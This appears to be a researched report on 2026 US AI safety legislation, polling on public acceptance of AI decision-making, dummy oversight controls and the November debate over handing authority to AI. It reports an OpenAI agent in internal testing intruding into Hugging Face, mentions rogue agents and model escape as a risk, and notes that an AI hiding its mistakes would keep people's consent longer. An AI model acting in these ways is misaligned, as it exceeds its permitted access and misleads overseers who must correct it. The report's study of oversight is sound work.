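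### What Washington did in 2026

The federal government became much more active on AI safety in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, he says, the White House had dismissed the security risks and mostly tried to override state laws on AI safety.

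In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review before release. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the government also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, then lifted them at the end of the month. For a few weeks, American officials used trade law as a makeshift way to shut off public access to the two models.

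The July incidents led to more deliberate proposals for control. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release. Two days later, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill on AI off switches.

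The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. Defying an emergency shutdown order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

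Rep. Ted Lieu's office used the AI Policy Institute's poll to promote the bill, claiming in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that 86% of voters support "this exact kind" of shutdown requirement. The poll doesn't show that, because the pollsters specified no shutdown mechanism and didn't ask whether Homeland Security should be able to order a shutdown.

The bill also fits the Hugging Face incident less well than its sponsors suggest. The shutdown order would apply to deployed models that cause, or could cause, catastrophic harm, but the agent at Hugging Face was in an internal test and did much less damage. A required off switch wouldn't help a company notice a problem in time, although the bill's incident-reporting rules might help other companies learn from what happened.

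Lieu argued in August that Congress had to pass the bill that year, but very little happened afterwards. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills, which came from a broader AI package, had reached a vote of the full House. The Senate was on holiday in early September, while reports of rogue agents were still arriving (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

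### The leaked bill and the three that followed

On 16 October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require testing, safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. But according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

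In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June export controls support his argument, since the government imposed them without going to court first. But involving a judge has some merit. Officials who can withdraw a product overnight can also do it to punish a company, and most Americans have little confidence in how the government would regulate AI.

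Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger rules on 30 November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. His proposals include letting the government block unsafe models and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so.

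*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the mildest and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, and let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months.

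Set against what people told the pollsters, the position in early December was as follows.

| What people favour | Support | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 86% | No federal requirement; the AI Kill Switch Act would create one |
| Required safety standards | 78%, against 8% for no regulation | Some state laws, as in California and New York; the SAFE AI Act would set federal standards |
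| Required review before release | 65%, against 22% for voluntary review | Voluntary under the June order; the MONITOR Act would require approval |
| No smarter-than-human AI until people can control it | 82% | No law; Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban |
| A slower pace | 64% think AI is developing too fast | No law; the SAFE AI Act would allow limits |
| Letting states regulate, at least until Congress does | 70% | Congress has not overridden state laws; Anthropic's draft would override some |

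Americans therefore have almost none of these measures in federal law, though companies have adopted some voluntarily and the European Union has legislated for others. The voluntary review is less voluntary than it sounds, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's existing approach into law. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

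### Did opinion cause any of this?

Public opinion alone doesn't produce legislation, or Congress would have acted earlier. In April 2025, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg's two rounds of interviews give a better test because Washington's approach changed dramatically between them. The first round ended in March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement, and the second ran from mid-June to mid-July. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error.

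Incidents fit the timing much better. The Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, and Lieu's office presented it as a response to that episode and to the trouble over Anthropic's models. Incidents also set off an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry uses the commission's existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it needed no new law or public support.

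On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. A court will have to decide whether that makes developing it unlawful, regardless of how many people want AI to slow down.

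The influence of public opinion is hardest to separate from that of lobbying in the argument over state laws. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft released in June, which would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, while trade unions and consumer groups attacked the override. Only 16% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, an outcome that both the public and some experienced lobbyists wanted.

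Public opinion probably matters most by making it easier for politicians to act. Incidents gave Lieu and Moran a reason to introduce their bill in July 2026, and a poll in which 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch made it easier for a Republican to sponsor it. Without that support, the incidents might have led only to hearings. This is a guess based on the order of events, and it can't be tested.

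### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They write that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

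That probably overstates it. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the same NBC question as being about data centres, which 23% of voters called crucial and another 33% a major factor. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took tough positions on data centres throughout their campaigns. But opponents of data centres often have local reasons. When Quinnipiac asked them in March, 72% chose electricity costs and 64% water use from a list of three reasons that didn't include losing control of AI.

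Opposition to data centres has some connection to concern about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good are the ones who oppose a data centre nearby. But CBS News (2026) describes the election as a verdict on the economy and on Trump, and Wiblin, who wants strong AI laws, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause of the swing, so hardly anyone can have voted mainly for an off switch.

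Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Wiblin thinks a kill-switch law might attract a very large majority. It might need one, because Trump opposes binding rules on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

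States can pass laws without the president's signature. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. The dispute over whether federal law should override state law therefore matters more, because a weak federal law that did so could leave people with fewer control measures than they would have had without it.

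## Would people put up with being overruled or ignored by AI?

No known survey asks people whether they would accept an AI system that gave their interests little or no weight. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that they rarely covered AI with general human-level ability. The reviewers define acceptance as willingness to use AI, which leaves out tolerating it for lack of a choice and endorsing it on reflection. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about who should make decisions and experiments on how much people value having a say. It suggests that most people will use AI, that many tolerate more of it than they want, and that very few would endorse letting it make the final decision on something important.

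A system can overrule someone without ignoring her. A hospital's triage program might give full weight to a patient's pain and still put a sicker person ahead of her, as a good nurse would. An indifferent program would put her wherever suited its goal. Surveys rarely draw this distinction, because they ask whether AI should decide, not how it would treat the people affected. If few people want AI in general to have the last word, presumably even fewer would want that for an indifferent AI.

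### Using AI without wanting it in charge

The clearest evidence comes from a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In the survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. The survey also covered five decisions about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten people would leave any of these to AI without human supervision. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% thought AI should play no part in it. Most of the rest would let AI help a person decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

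A market research company recruited these people online and filled quotas for age, race and so on, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 72% and less than 10% is far too wide for the sampling method to explain.

The reasons behind the answers are less clear. People might reject an AI parole judge because it would make more mistakes than a human one, because nobody could argue with it, or because they think a person should take responsibility for keeping someone in prison. A more accurate system would address only the first objection. Some people might like a decision-maker with no feelings about them, since it would hold no grudges and have no friends to favour. But impartiality means giving everyone's interests equal weight, and an indifferent judge would give them no weight at all.

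People are more relaxed about AI that assists them. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed a random sample of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Of these, 73% would let AI assist them at least a little with everyday tasks, but only 13% would let it assist them a lot. Majorities also thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for benefit fraud (70%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

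One possible reason people welcome AI in a police investigation but reject it as a matchmaker is that a detective can check a computer's suggestion against other evidence. Another is that most people expect to look for love at some point but don't expect to be a suspect. Someone who has never claimed benefits may be content for AI to scrutinise those who do, but we can infer little from her answer about how she would feel if it stopped her own payments by mistake. Surveys of the general public can therefore overstate how acceptable a system is to the people it makes decisions about.

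Using AI is also poor evidence of endorsing it. NORC polled 1,090 American adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and found that 62% used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally. Only 5% trusted its information a lot, and 54% expected AI to make American society worse over the next 20 years. Among users, 31% of those who used it daily, 47% of those who used it weekly and 63% of those who used it occasionally expected this. Weighted by group size, that is nearly half of all AI users.

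These people aren't necessarily inconsistent, because one person who gives up AI loses its help without changing society, just as one driver who stays home doesn't clear the traffic. The endorsement figures also vary with the question. Rutgers found that 46% of adults were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but nearly all of them must still have wanted a human to make the final call.

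### When people have no real choice

Tolerance of AI is harder to measure, because people who put up with something behave much like people who like it. AI use at work gives some indication of the difference. Rutgers found that 44% of employed Americans used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job required AI was using it, about seven in ten of those who used it at work had to, though some of them would no doubt have chosen it anyway.

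Kennedy and colleagues asked people how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives. In response, 57% said "not too much" or none, and only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. The survey also found that 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier, while 17% were comfortable with what they had. In the same survey, 62% of adults interacted with AI at least several times a week, so at least 19% were frequent users who felt they had little or no control over its use.

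It is easy to agree that you want "more control" when the question mentions no trade-offs, and the figure covers many different wishes. One person may want to turn off the AI summaries in her search results, and another may want an employer to stop screening applicants with AI. Even so, the 6-point rise in a year suggests that people aren't simply getting used to the situation.

In medicine, patients often don't know enough to accept or refuse AI. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* covers a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. The headline overstates the result a little, because the 53% includes people who felt they had "not too much" control over AI in their care. In the survey, 63% wanted more say over whether AI was used, and 46% weren't sure whether it had been. White adults were the most likely to feel they had little or no control, at 60%, compared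 with 40% to 43% of Hispanic, Black and Asian adults.

If patients don't know that AI reads their scans, a hospital can't take a lack of complaints as a sign that they accept it. In the Pew survey, about 80% wanted to know if AI was used to analyse scans, make diagnoses or explain lab results, and 56% wanted to know even if it only scheduled their appointments. Rutgers found that 76% or 77% supported making employers, companies and schools disclose when AI evaluates people, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

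Telling people that AI is being used lets them accept it or object to it, but doesn't give them an alternative. If the only hospital in town uses AI to decide who gets surgery first, patients who learn this from a notice on the wall still have to tolerate it to have surgery there.

### What people will give up to have a say

Survey answers usually have little consequence for the people who give them, so it helps to look at experiments in which control could affect people's earnings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for more accurate predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much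 participants who chose the model could change its predictions.

| What people could change | Chose the model, laboratory study (288 people) | Chose the model, online study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| Each prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
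| Each prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

People were much more willing to use the model if they could change its predictions, and it hardly mattered how much they could change them. In the online study, participants earned a bonus of 50 cents if their average error was no more than 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for every further 5. The model's usual error of 17.5 percentiles would earn them 20 cents. Adjusting every prediction by 2 percentiles in the right direction could cut the error to 15.5 at best, which would still earn 20 cents. Being allowed to make this adjustment was therefore worth nothing at the model's usual accuracy, yet it raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 68%. On average, people moved the predictions by only 1.3 of the 2 percentiles allowed.

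Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't particularly want more of it. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to use a model again.

People who could adjust the model were also better off, because they used it more and it predicted more accurately than they did. This benefit depended on the model being designed for the participants' own goal of accurate predictions. The experiment left out the students whose ranks the model predicted. Their position most resembles being overruled, but they had no say and were not asked for their views.

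Economists have tried to measure how much money control is worth to people. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired up participants and let one of them either make a decision about a risky project or hand it over to the other. The researchers asked her how much effort the other person would have to put in before she would hand over the decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds. Later they offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked how much guaranteed money she would take in place of each.

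A participant who cared only about the money would have valued the two gambles equally. Most participants put a higher value on the gamble that came from handing over the decision, by about 17% on average. Somebody who valued her own gamble at $10 had, in effect, refused to let another person decide unless she got about $11.70, so being in charge was worth about $1.70 to her.

If the same premium applied to AI, a system would have to be about 17% better than its users at making decisions before the average person willingly gave up control. But the people in the experiment were giving control to another person, and the premium for a machine could be larger or smaller.

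Some evidence suggests that people may be less resistant to algorithms than research on distrust of them implies. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people already rely on algorithms to choose routes, films and even dates. In their experiments, people estimating a number gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

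These results are fairly consistent. People may not mind whether outside advice comes from a person or a machine, but they are reluctant to give up a decision they see as theirs. They also become less forgiving of a machine once they see it make mistakes. In an earlier study by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants were happy to rely entirely on an algorithm until they saw it make errors. Many then switched to a human forecaster, even if the human had done worse. An AI system that hid its mistakes might therefore keep people's consent longer than one that admitted them.

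### Would people accept AI in government?

Citizens rarely make government decisions themselves, so they may object less when AI takes one over from an official. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three scenarios, about tax administration, welfare claims and bail. Some scenarios described human officials doing the work, some described AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency, and some described AI with the same benefits and one of three problems. After each scenario, people rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control from 1 to 7.

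| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but officials lose the skills to work without AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, but nobody can properly see how AI reaches its decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can't fully challenge its decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |

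AI with benefits raised people's trust in the government but also made them feel they had lost some control. The loss was fairly small, at 0.36 points, and describing one of the problems added about 0.9 points more. In this experiment, then, people minded the use of AI much less than being unable to check it, undo it or appeal against it. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how people would feel about being ignored, since their objections have no effect on a decision that nobody can challenge.

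Part of the effect may come from a paragraph of bad news putting people in a worse mood. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't test a version in which the AI came with a good system of appeals, so their results show that people dislike losing such protections, but not that adding them would restore the sense of control.

Even among people who read only about human officials, 45% felt a lack of control, compared with 82% of those who read that the state had come to depend on AI. Of the people who read about human officials, 45% also wanted the state to use more AI. (Wuttke and colleagues report 45.4% for both, which may be a coincidence or an error.) But among people who read about one of the problems, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

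Other surveys find that many people would prefer AI to the humans who govern them. In 2021, IE University in Spain reported that about half of the Europeans it surveyed would give some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. The Collective Intelligence Project's global surveys about AI have found that many people trust AI more than their politicians. These findings are the best evidence against the view that people would never accept being overruled by a machine.

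This evidence has limits, however. Politicians are unpopular in many countries, so a preference for AI may mostly express frustration with them. A voter who replaces her member of parliament with an algorithm also gives up little personal control, because she never wrote the laws herself. But she could not vote the algorithm out, and it is unclear whether people consider this when they answer. The results from Wuttke and colleagues suggest that support would fall if the question mentioned it.

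Trust in AI also depends on politics. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had almost exactly swapped, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. The most likely explanation is the change of president, as with confidence in the government to regulate AI. Some people's trust in AI apparently reflects how much they trust whoever is in charge of it.

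### How much do safeguards change people's minds?

The poll that found 86% support for an off switch also tested how safeguards affect people's willingness to accept data centres in their area. The AI Policy Institute asked American voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules. The ban won by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow data centres with guardrails for their AI systems, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow them. A third of the support for a ban therefore depended on there being no AI-specific rules.

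The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lost their jobs, so we can't tell from the result which of these mattered. None of them dealt with electricity prices or water, the reasons Americans usually give for opposing a data centre. Either some of the opposition is about AI, or the offer of rules makes people feel better about the whole project.

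The institute also asked voters to choose between data centres with guardrails and data centres without them. Guardrails won by 73% to 6%, which the institute describes as most people in both parties accepting a local data centre. But voters could not refuse both. When people could refuse, only 47% were willing to have a data centre with guardrails nearby. The other 26 points are a fair measure of tolerance, since those people preferred the better of two data centres but did not necessarily want either.

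A 2024 survey experiment gives a better idea of how safeguards affect people's opinions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public and AI researchers whether they would support or oppose a hypothetical, state-of-the-art AI project at a technology company. Respondents were to suppose they believed the AI had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. One group read nothing about safeguards, a second read that there were none, and a third read that safeguards were in place. The safeguards protected the AI from painful experiences rather than protecting people from the AI, so the experiment is only an analogy.

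| What people read | Public: support | Public: oppose | AI researchers: support | AI researchers: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% | 54% | 20% |
| There are no safeguards | 21% | 60% | 22% | 56% |
| Safeguards are in place | 48% | 30% | 56% | 18% |

Learning that there were no safeguards halved the public's support and cut the researchers' support by even more. Support among people told that there were safeguards did not reliably differ from support among people who read nothing. It was 6 or 7 points higher among the public, but with about 250 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance.

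In the Bryson Gillette survey, about half of Americans expected companies to develop very capable AI with minimal safeguards. This fits badly with the simplest explanation, that people assume somebody has taken care of safety unless they hear otherwise, as they do when they board a lift. Perhaps people don't think about safeguards until somebody mentions that they are missing. Or they may give little credit to a company's promise of safeguards, since any company would make it. Researchers could test this last idea by having an independent inspector confirm the safeguards in one version of the question.

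The data-centre result may work the same way. The institute compared data centres that had guardrails with ones that explicitly had no rules, but never asked about data centres without mentioning rules. The drop from 57% to 38% could therefore be due more to alarm at the words "no rules" than to the appeal of guardrails.

Under any of the three explanations, a company with no safeguards does better by keeping quiet about it. On Dreksler and colleagues' figures, its project would get 42% public support if it said nothing and 21% if it disclosed the lack. Companies with safeguards gain very little by advertising them. If the public is to judge AI projects on how well they protect people, requiring companies to disclose missing safeguards would help more than publicity about the ones they have.

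### Controls that reassure people without working

If people accept a system more readily when they have some control over it, a company has a reason to offer something that only feels like control. This already happens in everyday life. The podcast and website 99% Invisible reports that New York officials admitted in the early 2000s that many of the city's pedestrian crossing buttons did nothing, and says the same may be true of some office thermostats and lift door-close buttons.

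In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues looked for this effect in social media. They gave people a feed with settings that supposedly changed which posts appeared first. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings had random effects.

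The self-blame is more worrying. Suppose a benefits system lets claimants rank their needs and then ignores the ranking. A claimant who gets the wrong help may conclude that she filled in the form badly and try again more carefully, not knowing that there is anything to object to.

A later study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), whose team included Vaccaro, tested for the effect again and found it much smaller than in the original study. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports wider evidence that people are not so easily fooled, from 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Some involved choices that made no difference, such as picking one of several lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

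A company therefore can't count on winning people over with a dummy switch. But lottery odds are easy to understand, and it is much harder to tell whether a setting has changed what an AI system does. A false control can do harm even if it makes nobody feel better, because it may stop people from looking for one that works or satisfy a regulator who checks only that a button exists.

A person whose job is to approve an AI system's decisions can also be a control of this kind. Wuttke and colleagues note that human oversight may exist on paper and fail in practice, because overseers trust the machine too much or don't have time to check it. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone, but about a third would let it help with hiring, so an employer has a strong incentive to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person never changes anything.

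Limiting how far people can change a good model's predictions can be sensible, and Dietvorst and colleagues recommend it because people's changes often make the predictions worse. But the same small concession would probably win people over just as well to a bad model, or to one that served somebody else's interests. Letting participants adjust predictions by 2 percentiles won over about 20% of them without giving them any real power over the result.

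An outsider could tell a working control from a dummy by measuring whether it changes outcomes. If staff at a benefits office review 10,000 refusals recommended by AI and reverse none of them, the AI might be flawless, or the staff might be approving everything without reading it. An inspector could find out by slipping in 100 refusals that she knows to be wrong. If the staff catch 90 of them, claimants have somebody who can overrule the AI, but if they catch only 5, the review is a dummy control.

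## Should people hand decisions to an AI that decides better?

Suppose the staff at that benefits office read every case and overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it, and the inspector finds that they are usually wrong when they overrule it. The staff really do check the AI, but the office would make better decisions without this check. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up such checks.

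### The November dispute

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. As she describes the reasoning, once an AI has proved better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, people who insist on keeping control are being irrational, and perhaps unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all.

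Executives at rival companies had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

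Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Mills the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprints in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view of AI for tasks is mixed.

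Mills's report and Amodei's denial can both be true, because she attributes the view to some employees, and the remarks she quotes from him mostly concern particular fields. For example, he told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that his post didn't address that remark. But Mills also quotes him as saying that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the post consistent with Amodei's public statements. The closest he found to the opposite view was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He doubts Amodei wrote the slide.

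Altman's record is also mixed. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* that Altman told Forbes in February he eventually wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. This doesn't contradict his opposition to handing society over to AI, but it supports Amodei's complaint that his rivals talk about human control while selling much the same automation.

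### The argument from lives saved

The argument for handing over a decision has four premises.

1. AI prevents more deaths than people do when it makes this kind of decision.
2. It also prevents more deaths alone than it does with a person who can overrule it.
3. If people keep the decision anyway, the extra deaths are a cost of refusing.
4. Nothing else that people would lose by handing it over outweighs those deaths.

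The argument for handing decisions to an AI that decides better is strong for driving. Well over 30,000 people die on American roads each year, so self-driving cars that halved the number of deaths would save more than 15,000 lives annually, and few people would consider steering a car essential to their freedom.

People often compare an AI only with an unaided human, but a human who reviews the AI's decisions may do better than either alone. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 200 of 10,000 patients and doctors working alone misdiagnose 600. If a doctor reviewing the AI's diagnoses corrects 100 of its mistakes but changes 50 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, 150 patients are misdiagnosed. If she changes 300 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, the total is 400, twice as many as with the AI alone. A hospital can measure whether review helps, though the answer may change as the AI improves and leaves fewer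 mistakes to correct.

The fourth premise conflicts with what people already accept. An adult can refuse a blood transfusion even when her surgeon is certain she will die without it, and hardly anyone concludes that the surgeon should decide. In October, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" so that people could have the benefits of AI and keep their agency. He meant hacks and scams under light regulation, but the same principle counts against handing decisions to an AI in order to save lives.

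However, the patient risks only her own life, while a man who insists on driving himself also endangers pedestrians, who didn't agree to the risk. The argument from lives saved is therefore strongest when one person's refusal puts other people in danger. It is weaker when a whole society knowingly accepts some risk to keep making its own decisions, as Amodei thinks a democracy should.

### Who judges "better"?

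Few decisions have a measure as clear as the number of car crashes. Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first would give 100 people aged 80 another 5 years each, and the second would give 20 people aged 30 another 50 years each. The first saves five times as many lives, but the second saves twice as many years of life (1,000 against 500). An AI could forecast all these numbers perfectly, but somebody would still have to tell it which to maximise, and that choice is the most important part of the decision.

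Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary of an essay by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, describes a real case from mathematics, in which OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts with solutions to nearly 400 difficult problems. This was a great success if the goal is to solve problems, but the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 1,000 members, replied that mathematicians "did not want this work done". Klein asks what such progress is worth if people can't understand it. A patient whose new drug depends on one of the results might answer differently from a mathematician.

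A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A system that saves 1,000 lives a year but could fail in a way that kills a million people does more harm than good, on average, if the chance of that failure is above 0.1% a year. The system would have to run for about 3,000 years without such a failure before its record alone showed, with 95% confidence, that the chance was lower. Running it in 3,000 cities for a year would provide equally strong evidence if the failures were independent, but copies of one model share the same faults and may all fail together. Self-driving cars make enough trips to build up a convincing record on ordinary crashes, but a single system in charge of a country's defences could not build up a similar record on catastrophic failures.

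### Can people take the decision back?

Klein's essay, translated by the Bulgarian site Taralej as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, begins with a thought experiment. Americans can press a red button that makes China the leading superpower, so far ahead that they can barely follow what is happening in science or the economy. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, and may not need to work. But they can never get control back. Klein thinks hopeful visions of AI offer much the same bargain, with machines in China's place. Readers who hesitate over the button but feel better about the machines most likely believe the machines would be kinder than a foreign government.

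Reversibility matters even to someone who cares only about the number of lives saved. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is as good as it looks and saves 1,000 lives a year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that causes 5,000 extra deaths a year. The fault would become obvious after one year.

| Choice, over 20 years | If the system is good (90%) | If it is faulty (10%) | Expected lives saved |
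|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over for good now | 20,000 saved | 100,000 lost | 8,000 |
| Hand over now and be able to take it back | 20,000 saved | 5,000 lost | 17,500 |
| Wait ten years, then hand over and be able to take it back | 10,000 saved | 5,000 lost | 8,500 |

In this example, waiting ten years for a system that people can switch off is worthwhile, even though thousands of people would probably die because of the delay. The argument from lives saved therefore supports building control measures first, unless the chance of a hidden fault is very small.

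People can lose the ability to take a decision back even if the AI doesn't resist. Drivers who haven't driven for twenty years can't safely take the wheel. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. Officials might then still have the legal power to overrule an AI but not know when they should.

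### When tasks add up to government

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but it gives little guidance on the cases in between. At the benefits office, an AI might start by checking forms, then rank claims by the risk of fraud, and later draft the rules on who qualifies, with the minister signing each draft unread. Each step is a task, but by the end the AI is making welfare policy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. This also seems closer to governing than to driving a car, even if the rules derive from human values.

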